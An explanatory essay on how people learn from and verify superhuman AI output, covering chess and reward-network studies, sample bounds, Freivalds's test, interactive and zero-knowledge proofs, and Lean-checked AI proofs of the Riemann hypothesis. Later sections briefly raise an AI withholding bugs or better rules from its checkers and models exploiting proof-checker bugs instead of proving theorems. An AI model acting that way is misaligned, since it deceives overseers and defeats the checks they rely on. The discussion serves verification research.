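Leading language models did badly when asked directly for such features, with Claude Fable 5 scoring 3.1 percent. Press and Golubev's method, BinProp, has a model build a stock of features by testing its suggestions on 200,000 chess positions, then pick the ones that fit the case. This raised Fable 5's score to 29.6 percent, but tossing a coin for each position would average about 35 percent on this measure. Positions in the same group resemble one another, so a feature tends to be right about nearly all or nearly none of them, and the lowest accuracy is often zero.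 A low average therefore doesn't mean the features are worthless. The researchers also used sets of ten features to judge positions, and the sets with higher scores agreed with the engine more often.

Fifteen titled chess players compared explanations from BinProp with those from direct prompting. They preferred BinProp's in 60 percent of 232 choices, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 48.5 to 70.9 percent, so the overall preference could be due to chance. The experiment did not test whether the explanations improved anyone's play.

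Many of BinProp's features are standard chess ideas, such as being ahead in material, which was true of 61.5 percent of winning positions and 5.5 percent of losing ones. BinProp mainly translates an engine's choice into terms that players already know. Schut and colleagues looked for ideas that such terms don't capture well, so they used examples instead of words.

Learning from chess programs has also been difficult because the strongest ones usually gave no explanations in words, while the systems that could talk played poorly. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) presents QUEEN, a small language model that narrows this gap by explaining its moves and playing at the level of a typical grandmaster. QUEEN analyses the positions after its most promising moves and combines these analyses into an explanation of the current position. Seven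 rounds of training on these combined explanations raised its rating from 1782 to 2697. This shows that explanations in words can carry enough chess knowledge to improve a machine's play, but a separate experiment is needed to test whether they also improve a human reader's play.

### Passing a discovery on

A discovery that one person learns from a machine can be lost if nobody else learns it from them. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues studied this with 1,155 online volunteers in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2026). Each volunteer had ten moves through a network of 12 linked locations to collect as many points as possible. Following a link could lose them 50 points or earn them up to 400, and they could see only the links leading out of their current location.

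The obvious strategy is to take the best link available each time, which earns at most 10 × 200 = 2,000 points. The best strategy starts by accepting three losses to reach a region where links pay 400, for a maximum of

$$3\times(-50)+7\times 400=2{,}650$$

People rarely find it because they avoid losses, and none of the 195 people in the first generation found it. The machine players found it in about five minutes of training, with 20,000 practice runs on 1,000 networks. They could not see further ahead than the volunteers and did no planning. Their advantage came from having more experience and trying moves that people avoid.

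The volunteers formed 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half the populations, machines took three of the eight places in the first generation and none afterwards. Each player in a later generation saw the average scores of five players from the generation before and chose one to learn from. On each of four networks, they watched that player's moves, copied them, tried the network on their own and got feedback. They then solved four new networks, and the next generation could learn from those solutions. All the networks were different, so nobody could succeed just by remembering a path.

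Human players were still using the strategy in the last generation of nine of the 15 populations that began with machines. In the other six, it appeared for a while and then died out. In the populations without machines, one person out of 600 discovered it, and four others learned it from that person.

| Generation | Average lead of the populations that began with machines | 95% confidence interval |
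|---|---|---|
| Second, which could watch the machines | 405 points | 293 to 514 |
| Fifth, three human generations later | 229 points | 72 to 407 |

The lead shrank by more than 40 percent but remained clear. In each generation after the first, about 30 to 50 percent of the players in these populations wrote that players should accept losses on purpose. Nobody passed these notes on, so the later players worked the idea out from watching moves. The players who could state the strategy and use it on new networks had learned it by any reasonable test.

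The conditions helped the machine's strategy spread. Players could see who had scored best, 87 percent chose the top scorer, and the strategy fits in one sentence. Brinkmann and colleagues had to run pilot experiments to find a task of suitable difficulty, because people discovered the easier strategies without a machine, and strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves were too hard to learn and pass on. The experiment therefore shows that machine discoveries can survive among people, but not that they usually do. "Beyond human discovery" here means beyond what volunteers discovered in a few minutes of practice, and people with more time might well have found the strategy.

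Go players have one advantage over the populations in the experiment, because their programs are still available. If the members of a club forget why a corner pattern works, any of them can consult the program again. In the experiment, the machines disappeared after one generation, and a population that lost the strategy had to rediscover it.

### Learning from a model and learning when to trust it

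People can also be shown a machine's whole rule. Jiang, Argote and Singh (2025), in *Learning in Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 288 people to predict house prices with the help of machine-learning models. Some models were transparent, so people could see how they reached a prediction, and others were black boxes. The experiment distinguished between learning *from* the model, a form of absorbing that improves a person's own later predictions, and learning *about* the model, which improves reliance by helping a person judge how much weight to give its advice.

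Transparency helped people learn from models, particularly when the models used few factors. This fits ordinary experience and the sample bounds for small hypothesis classes. Someone can remember a formula based on floor area, age and district and use it without the computer, but not one with sixty factors.

People were less likely, however, to discount good advice from black boxes and more complicated transparent models. This may be because people who see a simple formula notice what it leaves out and then overrule it too often. People who initially predicted poorly gained most from transparent models of moderate complexity. Strong predictors did best with black boxes, since they had less to learn and were more likely to ignore advice they should have taken.

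A company that judges a system only by how accurate its staff are while using it might therefore choose a black box for its best people and never notice that they learned less from it. To measure what they have learned, it would have to test them without the system.

### When the lessons worked

The learners' expertise mattered in chess because a beginner would think that moving the bishop to g5 and back was a waste. The four champions already knew about weakened kings and long-term sacrifices, so they needed to learn only how these ideas fitted together. But the volunteers who worked on the reward networks had no relevant expertise, and they learned a strategy that almost nobody had found alone. Expertise seems to matter when the examples use ideas that only experts have. It can also leave people with less to gain, as it did for the strong house-price predictors.

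Quick feedback was a more consistent advantage. The champions saw AlphaZero's continuation for each practice puzzle, Go players can have a program score every move of a game, and the volunteers got their points immediately. A learner with feedback this quick can try an idea, see it fail and try again many times in an afternoon. Even a simple idea would be hard to learn this way if it concerned a medical treatment whose effects take five years to appear.

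The ideas also had to be short enough to demonstrate. A shoulder hit takes one move, and the champions' plans took up to about a dozen. Brinkmann and colleagues' failed pilots suggest that length itself is an obstacle, even in a simple game with instant scores. The number of examples matters less if a teacher picks them well, as teaching theory predicts. Each champion had at most 16 worked puzzles, all selected because the same few concepts explained AlphaZero's choices.

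AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins far better than people can, but Brinkmann and colleagues point out that it has not yet given biologists new intuitions of the kind that Go players got from AlphaGo. Biologists can use a predicted shape, and check it in a laboratory, without getting better at predicting the next one themselves. The network's knowledge may be impossible to summarize, or it may contain teachable ideas that nobody has yet extracted.

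## Why checking can cost less than learning

A biologist can check a network's prediction of a protein's shape by measuring the shape in the laboratory. A few hundred such checks are enough to judge how reliable the network is, however complicated it is. Learning a rule takes more work the more complicated the rule is, so checking a very complicated rule can take a tiny fraction of the work of learning it.

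### Testing a finished rule

Suppose a machine supplies a finished rule for spotting poisonous mushrooms, and someone tries it on m random ones. If the rule mislabels a share ε or more of all mushrooms, its chance of getting all m right is at most e^(−εm), just as when a bad rule happens to fit a learner's examples. To keep this chance down to δ, the tester needs

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

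For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 300. If a rule makes no mistakes on 300 random mushrooms, we can therefore be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 1 percent.

The formula for testing a rule is the one for learning from a finite class, with a single rule in the class. The term ln|H| is then zero, so the number of examples doesn't depend on how complex the rule is. For rules of 1,000 binary digits, 69,600 examples, or 145 days of study, were enough to learn from, while the test takes 300 examples, or about five hours. For a network with 100 billion weights of 16 binary digits each, the learning formula gives about 110 trillion examples, but the test still takes 300.

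The 95 percent describes the test, not any particular rule. Out of a thousand rules with an error rate of exactly 1 percent, about 49 would pass by luck, so a machine that can keep submitting rules may eventually get a bad one through. But if the machine fixes all thousand rules in advance, the tester can try them on the same mushrooms, and about 990 mushrooms are enough to be 95 percent sure that no bad rule passes. A tester who did this for every rule in a class would be learning by elimination, and would need as many examples as any other learner who works that way.

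Someone also has to know the true labels. If the person who labels the test mushrooms gets 1 percent of them wrong, even a perfect rule will fail the test about 95 percent of the time. The tester can look into each disagreement, so these errors take some effort to resolve but do little harm. Labels from a source that makes the same mistakes as the machine are worse, because then a bad rule passes.

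The other condition is that later mushrooms resemble the tested ones. A rule that works in these woods may fail in others, and a rule that gives correct answers until 31 December and wrong ones afterwards will pass any test in December. Rare errors are hard to detect even when the mushrooms stay the same. To show that a rule errs less than once in a million cases, a person must check three million cases without finding a mistake, which would take 25 working years at one case a minute.

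### Freivalds's test of a matrix product

A random sample is a poor way to find a single mistake. If one entry in a table of a million is wrong, 300 random entries will include it 0.03 percent of the time. Some claims can be checked with a much better test. The standard example is the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds's test for whether two matrices (here, square tables of numbers) have been multiplied correctly.

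Suppose a machine claims that A times B equals C, where

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}$$

The last entry should be 50. A verifier who doesn't want to redo the multiplication can do this instead:

1. Toss a coin for each column to get a list r of zeros and ones, say (1, 1).
2. Multiply B by r, which gives (11, 15).
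3. Multiply A by that result, which gives (41, 93).
4. Multiply C by r, which gives (41, 94), and compare.

The results differ, so C is wrong. With r = (1, 0), both sides would have been (19, 43) and the verifier would have missed the mistake. Two of the four possible lists for r expose the mistake.

The chance of catching a wrong answer is at least one half, whatever the size of the matrices. Let D be the difference between the true product and C. If C is wrong, D has a non-zero entry d in some row. With all the coin tosses fixed except the one that multiplies d, the row's total differs by d between the two outcomes of that toss, so at least one outcome gives a non-zero total and reveals the error. Twenty rounds with fresh tosses reduce the chance of accepting a wrong product to less than one in a million, and a correct product always passes.

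Each round of the test takes about n² multiplications for matrices with n rows, because multiplying by zeros and ones requires no computation. Computing the product by the school method takes n³. For n = 10,000, twenty rounds of the test take two billion multiplications, while the school method takes a trillion.

Until recently, nobody could rule out a method that computes the product in almost as few operations as the test needs to check it. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that OpenAI published algorithms in October 2026 whose operation count grows at a rate arbitrarily close to n^2.25, and proved on 24 November that no exact method using the four arithmetic operations has a lower exponent. Scott Aaronson was most surprised that anyone could prove a lower bound above 2 on the exponent. The result also refutes a September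 preprint by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun, which put the exponent at 2.

So checking a product takes less computation than computing it, at least for large enough matrices. Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026) gives the minimum for computing the product as half of n^2.25 multiplications or divisions, which is 500 million for n = 10,000. One round of the test takes 100 million, so twenty rounds would take 2 billion, more than the proven minimum. The ratio of that minimum to one round of the test grows only with the fourth root of n.

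### Claims with no short certificate

Freivalds's verifier needs only the answer from the machine. Other claims are easy to check only with a certificate. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, Cook (2024) gives the example of confirming a factorisation by multiplying two 1,000-digit primes, which anyone can do in a split second.

Claims that something does not exist are harder to check. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes how Keld Helsgaun found a round trip of 855,597 units through 24,978 places in Sweden in March 2003. Anyone with the map data could confirm its length by adding up the distances. To show that no shorter trip existed, researchers had to rule out all the alternatives, which took another fourteen months and the equivalent of 85 years on one processor.

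Long before that, they had a partial result that would have been good enough for a delivery company. By June 2003 they had proved that no trip could be shorter than 855,528 units, so a better one would save at most 69 units, or less than a hundredth of one percent.

### Questioning a stronger prover

Claims without a known short certificate may still be easy to check if the verifier can ask questions. In an **interactive proof**, the verifier exchanges messages with a prover and uses randomness to choose its questions. The procedure must have **completeness**, meaning that an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim with high probability. It must also have **soundness**, meaning that no prover, however powerful or dishonest, can convince the verifier of a false claim except with very small probability.

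The main tool is the sum-check protocol. Take the rule "poisonous if it has both a ring and white gills, or if it has scales", and suppose a prover claims that it makes exactly five of the eight kinds poisonous. Write x for the ring, y for the gills and z for the scales, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. Then the polynomial

$$g(x,y,z)=xy+z-xyz$$

equals 1 for the poisonous kinds and 0 for the others, so the claim is that its eight values add up to 5.

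In the first round, the prover adds up g over the four combinations of gills and scales, leaving x unknown, and gets 2 + x. The verifier checks that the values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 5, then replaces x with a random number, such as 2, even though x is only ever 0 or 1 for a real mushroom. The prover then has to show that the remaining sum, with x = 2, is 4. The later rounds do the same for y and z.

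| Round | Prover sends | Verifier checks | Random number | Value still to prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + x | 2 + 3 = 5 | x = 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 + 2y | 1 + 3 = 4 | y = 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 − 5z | 6 + 1 = 7 | z = 4 | −14 |

Finally, the verifier itself computes g(2, 3, 4) = 6 + 4 − 24 = −14. The result matches, so the verifier accepts.

Suppose the prover falsely claims that there are six poisonous kinds. Sending the true line, 2 + x, would expose the false claim because its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 5, so the prover has to send a false line, such as 2 + 2x. The two lines agree only at x = 0. If the verifier picks 2, the prover must defend the value 6 when the true value is 4, and needs another false line in the next round. Unless a random number happens to fall where a false line meets the true one, the prover will still be defending a false value at the last step, when the verifier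 computes g and sees that the value is wrong.

With thirty features, the verifier would pick numbers below a prime slightly larger than 2³⁰ and keep only remainders after division by that prime. If the prover's polynomials are again straight lines, a false claim has less than a 1 in 30 million chance of being accepted. The verifier computes g once, whereas counting directly would require computing it more than a billion times.

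Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan introduced this method, and in 1990 Adi Shamir extended it to prove that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of questions for which an interactive proof can convince a verifier that runs in polynomial time. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such question is whether White can force a win within n² moves from a given position in a version of chess on an n-by-n board. If White can, a sufficiently powerful prover could convince an ordinary computer of it, even though no one could ever read through all the variations.

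A gap between computing an answer and checking it has now been proven here too, at least in arithmetic. The determinant of a two-by-two matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc, and its **permanent** is ad + bc. Fast methods exist for the determinant of larger matrices, but NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports a proof by Anthropic's Claude that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications computes the permanent. OpenAI published an independent proof on the same day, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*. Yet the protocol of Lund and his colleagues lets a verifier confirm the value of a permanent in polynomially many steps. A program that works on the numbers' binary digits might still compute the permanent that quickly, since the proofs cover only arithmetic on whole values.

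### What the prover has to compute

Soundness holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power, which is reassuring for anyone questioning a machine much more capable than themselves. Completeness is less reassuring, because an honest prover may lack the computing power to prove a true claim. In the first round of sum-check, an honest prover who works directly from the definition adds up g over half of all the kinds. With thirty features, that is about half a billion values, which a laptop can easily add up, but with 300 features no computer could do it.

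Better algorithms help somewhat. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* explains that the algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October also counts the solutions of certain logical formulas. A prover can therefore find such a count faster than most researchers thought possible, though still not in polynomial time.

Real AI systems have limited computing power, so a protocol is useful only if an honest prover can run it efficiently. In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum built such a protocol for computations that split into many steps a computer can do in parallel. Their prover does only polynomially more work than the computation itself requires. The verifier's work is roughly proportional to the length of the input, so a person with a phone could use such a protocol to check a data centre's calculation.

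The protocols also need the claim in mathematical form. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, points out that the argument for IP = PSPACE fails when the rule is a person's judgement, available only by asking that person. In the mushroom example, the verifier needed g(2, 3, 4), which anyone can compute from the formula, but a mushroom expert can't judge a specimen whose value for "ring" is 2. Nayebi adds that later work on debate between AI systems avoids this problem by requiring efficient provers. That requirement excludes cases in which a system efficiently finds a good strategy but can't produce a record of its computation short enough for a person to verify.

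### Convinced without learning anything

In a **zero-knowledge proof**, a verifier becomes certain of a claim without learning anything else. The science writer 森山 (2026) explains the idea in *「本当のゼロトラスト」を支える基盤となるゼロ知識証明* with the traditional story of Ali Baba's cave. Two passages lead into the cave and meet at a door that opens only to a spell. The prover enters one passage while the verifier waits outside, not knowing which. The verifier then calls out a passage at random, and the prover has to come out of it. A prover who doesn't know the spell will be on the wrong side of the door half the time, so the chance of succeeding twenty times in a row is less than one in a million.

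The verifier never hears the spell, and nothing else leaks out either. If the verifier filmed all twenty rounds, two friends who don't know the spell could make an identical film by recording many attempts and deleting the failures. The verifier could therefore learn nothing from the real film that isn't also in the fake one. For the same reason, the real film won't convince anybody else. Mathematicians likewise call a proof zero-knowledge if the verifier, working alone, could have produced an equally convincing-looking record of the conversation.

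In a similar game, the prover claims to have coloured the points of a network with three colours so that linked points differ. In each round the prover swaps the three colours around at random and puts each point's colour in a locked box. The verifier picks a link at random and opens the two boxes at its ends. If the colouring is valid, the verifier sees two different colours chosen at random, which reveals nothing about the prover's colouring. If it isn't valid, at least one link will fail the check. For a network with 100 links, a prover without a valid colouring would pass 1,000 rounds less than once in 20,000 attempts.

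Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed that the method extends beyond networks, because any claim with a short certificate can be translated into a claim about colouring a network. They also showed that encryption can replace the boxes if one-way functions exist. One claim of this kind is "This theorem has a formal proof of at most a million lines." A company could therefore, in principle, convince mathematicians that it has a proof of a conjecture, and so that the conjecture is true, without showing them any of the steps or helping them understand why it is true.

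In practical versions, as 森山 describes them, the prover replaces the conversation with one short piece of data that anyone can check quickly. Blockchains use these proofs to confirm transactions. The most common kind relies on elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large quantum computer could break, and Hitachi developed a quantum-resistant alternative in 2020. These short proofs are sound only against provers who can't break the cryptography behind them. This guarantee is weaker than sum-check's, and the difference matters most when the prover is a machine that is better than people at finding flaws in cryptography.

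### Checking that no better rule exists

Interactive proofs can sometimes check whether a better rule exists, which the 300-case test does not directly show. Suppose a machine produces a rule that mislabels 10 percent of mushrooms and claims that no rule in some agreed class does better. Random tests confirm the 10 percent error rate, but they don't directly show whether the machine withheld or missed a better rule.

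Goldwasser, Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff took up this problem in 2021 under the name **PAC verification**. In the version that *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) sets out, the verifier sees only random labelled cases, while the untrusted prover can ask for the label of any case. With probability at least 1 − δ, the verifier should end up with a rule h that satisfies

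$$\text{error}(h)\le\alpha\cdot\text{opt}+\varepsilon$$

where opt is the error of the best rule in the class and α is a fixed factor. If the prover cheats, the verifier may reject the answer but should almost never accept a worse rule. According to *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026), the aim is for the verifier to use fewer labelled cases than it would need to learn the class alone.

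Checking an odd-number rule can be much easier than learning one. Nobody knows an efficient way to learn such a rule when, say, 10 percent of the labels have been flipped at random. But suppose a machine proposes which features the rule uses. If all kinds are equally common, any two odd-number rules disagree on exactly half of them. One of the two must be wrong wherever they disagree, so their error rates add up to at least 50 percent. If the machine's rule is wrong on 10 percent of the labels, every other odd-number rule is wrong on at least 40 percent. About 740 random mushrooms are therefore enough to measure the machine's error rate to within five percentage points and confirm that it has named the best rule.

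If the measured error were 45 percent, this shortcut would fail, because another rule could have an error of only 5 percent. The verifier would need the prover's help to exclude that possibility. Goldwasser and her colleagues gave a protocol for a broad class of rules that includes the odd-number rules. The verifier asks the prover to label many cases, including some whose labels the verifier already knows. Because the prover can't tell which cases these are, it risks being caught each time it lies.

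They also found a class for which verification takes far fewer examples than learning, with the number growing roughly with the square root of the VC dimension instead of the dimension itself. For another class, the verifier needs nearly as many examples as a learner. How much an untrusted expert can help therefore depends on the subject, and nobody has worked out which human subjects resemble which class.

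### Whether checking is easier than finding in general

Many people assume that checking a solution is easier than finding one. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the examples of sudoku, which takes a long time to solve and moments to check, and a website like Instagram, which takes engineers years to write although anyone can quickly see whether it works. Some AI alignment researchers object that this intuition comes from a biased sample. They argue that in computer science it comes from problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check by definition, and that in everyday life people mostly delegate tasks whose results they can judge.

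No one has proved that finding a solution is harder than checking one, even for problems in NP, since P might still equal NP. Aaronson wrote in November, according to Root.cz, that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off. Tel Aviv University's Or Zamir was more cautious, and Infobae quotes his estimate that the chance of someone settling the question had risen from perhaps 1 percent to 5 percent.

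In the objectors' favourite counterexample, finding a solution is easier than checking one. Anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a 7 and does nothing else. But Alan Turing proved that no method can tell for every program whether it will stop.

The usual reply is that nobody has to accept an arbitrary program. A customer who wants a program that stops can insist on a proof that it does, and reject any program that comes without a proof they can follow. Similarly, if a machine claims that a number is the product of two primes, the customer seems to have to factor the number to check the claim, but they can require the machine to supply the primes. A more general argument is that checking need not be harder than finding if the customer can choose what counts as a proof, because they can ignore whatever the machine sends and run a method for finding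 the answer, if one exists.

That argument is correct but doesn't help someone who lacks the resources to run the method. Requiring a proof works only if the machine can produce one. These limits matter most in software security. Wei's visitor can see that the website loads, but not that it has no security holes. If a program accepts a 64-digit binary input and misbehaves on just one of the roughly 18 billion billion possibilities, 300 random tests will almost never find it. An attacker needs only one such input, so the customer would have to check them all.

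In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike suggests using a second model to point out bugs. People are bad at finding bugs in a large code base, but they can judge much more easily whether a reported bug is real. This makes part of the problem checkable by certificate again, because a bug is itself proof that the program is flawed. Fixing every reported bug improves the program but doesn't certify that none are left. When the second model stops reporting bugs, the program may be clean, or the model may have missed some or be withholding them.

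Interactive proofs show that a claim about every possible case doesn't necessarily take much work to check. This weakens the objection when the claim has an exact mathematical form and the prover can do the work of proving it. Few customers can state "no security holes" that exactly. The objection therefore seems right as a warning against assuming that people can easily check whatever a capable system produces, but it is a much less convincing reason to give up on checking, because customers can often help decide what the system must hand over.

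Requiring certificates can mean rejecting useful advice, though. A chess program can prove a forced checkmate in twelve moves by listing the replies to every defence. It has no such proof for AlphaZero's quiet queen move to c1, so a player who accepted only proven moves would never play it. The player can instead test the move by having strong programs play a few hundred games from that position, with and without it, and counting the wins.

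## AI proofs that computers have checked and people have not yet understood

The best evidence a machine can give for a mathematical claim is a complete formal proof, because a computer can check every step. Such a proof can be much longer than anything a person would read. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, who had found the Jacobian counterexample with Anthropic's model in July, released 17 million lines of Lean code that prove the Riemann hypothesis. Computers had checked all of the code by the next day, but Alpöge does not yet understand every argument in the proof.

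### The Riemann hypothesis

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function. Dunn Lab's *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (2026), an interactive explainer that Claude Fable 5.2 wrote for Casey Dunn of Yale, starts with Leonhard Euler's discovery that a sum over all whole numbers equals a product over the primes:

$$\zeta(s)=\frac{1}{1^s}+\frac{1}{2^s}+\frac{1}{3^s}+\cdots=\frac{1}{1-2^{-s}}\times\frac{1}{1-3^{-s}}\times\frac{1}{1-5^{-s}}\times\cdots$$

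At s = 2 both sides equal π²/6, or about 1.645. The right-hand side uses only primes, so the function carries information about how they are spread out. Mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the function is zero only at points with real part 1/2. If he was right, a standard formula for the number of primes up to x is never off by much more than the square root of x. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes up to a trillion. The formula gives 38,263 too many, and Riemann's conjecture would guarantee an error below 1.1 million.

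Alpöge built on a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove an analogue of the Riemann Hypothesis in an easier setting. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a long chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has since set out the argument in 15 steps, which Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* summarises. One central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large, two properties that are hard to combine. In the simplest case, a whole number divisible by 1,000 and strictly between −1,000 and 1,000 has to be zero.

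In a footnote to his announcement, Alpöge admitted that he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his account of them, taken from a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* adds that he has only limited mastery of higher-rank automorphic forms, which the proof uses. He had also mentioned a written version of more than 250,000 pages. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that three days later he called this figure a joke and conceded that the Lean code was "full of garbage".

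The code itself is no joke. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* puts it at 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. For someone who reads one line a second, eight hours a day, that comes to

$$\frac{17{,}374{,}215}{3{,}600\times 8}\approx 603\text{ days}$$

with no days off and no time to think. At a minute a line and 250 working days a year, it would take about 145 years.

### What people still have to inspect

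Lean accepts a proof only if a small program called the kernel confirms that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. But the kernel can't check whether the theorem proved is the one people care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, sets out tests to run on AI-written Lean code before trusting it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported on 21 November that Alpöge's proof passed them all.

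Somebody has to read the statement. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, already contained one, which Loeffler and Stoll had described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). In ordinary notation it says that for every complex number s,

$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\},\quad s\neq 1\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

The zeta function has no value at 1, but functions in Lean need a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one there. The condition s ≠ 1 keeps that value from affecting the statement. Small details like this can change a theorem's meaning. If someone had typed "real" instead of "complex", the statement would have been easy to prove, because the function's only real zeros are the ones the statement excludes. In Klowden and Tao's example, a similar slip, allowing zero, makes Fermat's last theorem false.

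A reader also has to check the definition of ζ and the definitions it depends on, but this takes far less work than reading the proof. The statement existed before the proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to fit what Claude could prove. Readers can also test a definition by checking its consequences. Root.cz reports that computers have confirmed some concrete results about primes that follow from the theorem.

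The theorem proved in the code must then match the statement that people read. For the Riemann proof, two independent comparison tools confirmed the match. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code, but theHigherGeometer (2026), a user of the social network Mathstodon, quotes Buzzard's finding that for about 38 of 290 theorems, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, in full generality, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who hears that a paper comes with Lean code will probably assume that the code proves the result in the title.

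The axioms also need checking, because a proof can assume whatever its author couldn't prove. Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the five main theorems in Alpöge's code rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Later, on 29 November, the organisation Axiom Math announced an extension of the method to a wider family of zeta functions. The code for this extension uses three extra axioms that stand for theorems in the literature. Somebody still has to confirm that the axioms match those theorems, because an axiom that is slightly too strong could be false, and one can prove anything from a false axiom.

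*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in 2026 in the number of bugs found in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers, after AI models became good at finding them. People began to worry that a model might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner hasn't seen a model try this unless someone had asked it to.

The usual protection is to run several checkers written by different programmers. Suppose three checkers each have a 1 percent chance of accepting a bad proof. The chance that all three accept it is one in a million if their bugs are independent, but still 1 percent if they share one mistaken idea about Lean's logic. Breitner therefore built con-leche, a checker with a formal proof, relative to standard set theory, that it never accepts a proof of something false. HeadTopics reports that con-leche took about three minutes to accept Alpöge's proof.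 The communities ran their checkers on a bare export of the proof so malicious code in the source files could not interfere.

A program also had to check con-leche's own proof, so readers still have to trust some software. But all these checkers seem far less likely to be wrong about the same proof than referees are to miss an error in a long paper.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two much shorter versions, both written by Claude. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* reports that the new versions prove the same results as the original.

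| Version | Lines of Lean | Eight-hour days at one line a second | Eight-hour days at one line a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17,374,215 | 603 | 36,196 |
| Rewritten for readability | about 300,000 | 10 | 625 |
| Rewritten to be compact | about 76,000 | 3 | 158 |

ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* describes how volunteers had already tried to trim the original. They found that the final argument takes up only 6.6 percent of it. The rest builds the tools this argument needs, including whole theories that Mathlib lacked. Deleting everything the main theorems never use would have saved at most about 8 percent, and the volunteers never got the trimmed version to compile.

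Sernau instead unpacked the definitions into one long, flat argument, looked for steps he could merge or drop, even from files far apart, and repacked the result. Some parts needed new arguments, one of which removed everything connected with Vandiver's conjecture, an old question in number theory. His proof appeared five days after the first and is less than half a percent as long, so the original length was a very poor measure of how complicated the idea is.

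A shorter proof isn't necessarily easier to understand. The version meant for readers is about four times as long as the compact one because it includes more explanation. According to ITHome, no mathematician had read the new proof through when it came out, and no paper accompanied it. Rubinstein used software to check the compact version, finishing on 26 November. He is also preparing a written account with help from Claude and two other AI systems. By 22 November it had reached 265 pages, and several intermediate results still lacked a proof that researchers can readily follow. Root.cz mentions two other write-ups, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, that also relied heavily on AI and that nobody has fully reviewed.

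People will learn from these write-ups, but the Lean certificate doesn't cover them. An earlier case shows how much a write-up and a certificate can differ.

### A valid certificate beside a different argument

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid's velocity and pressure change over time. A famous problem is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that the solution breaks down after a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI announced that this can happen, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) noted the next day that OpenAI had formulated the results fully in Lean. OpenAI also published a written proof of well over a hundred pages.

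Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. Their point is that it says nothing about whether the written proof is correct. They begin with a school-level example, the claim that

$$p(x)=x^3-x^2-x+1\ \ge\ 0\quad\text{for } x\ge -1$$

and this argument for it: the roots are −1, counted twice, and 1, counted once, so p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is non-negative because both factors are.

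The claim is true, but the argument is wrong in two places. Multiplying out (x − 1)(x + 1)² gives x³ + x² − x − 1, a different polynomial. And x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. At x = 0 the argument's formula gives −1, while the true value of p is 1. The correct factorisation counts the other root twice:

$$p(x)=(x-1)^2(x+1)$$

A square is never negative, and x + 1 isn't negative when x is at least −1, which proves the claim.

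Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write the faulty argument in Lean. ChatGPT instead returned a correct proof based on the correct factorisation, which Lean rightly accepted. A user who looked only at the result could easily conclude that Lean had confirmed the original argument.

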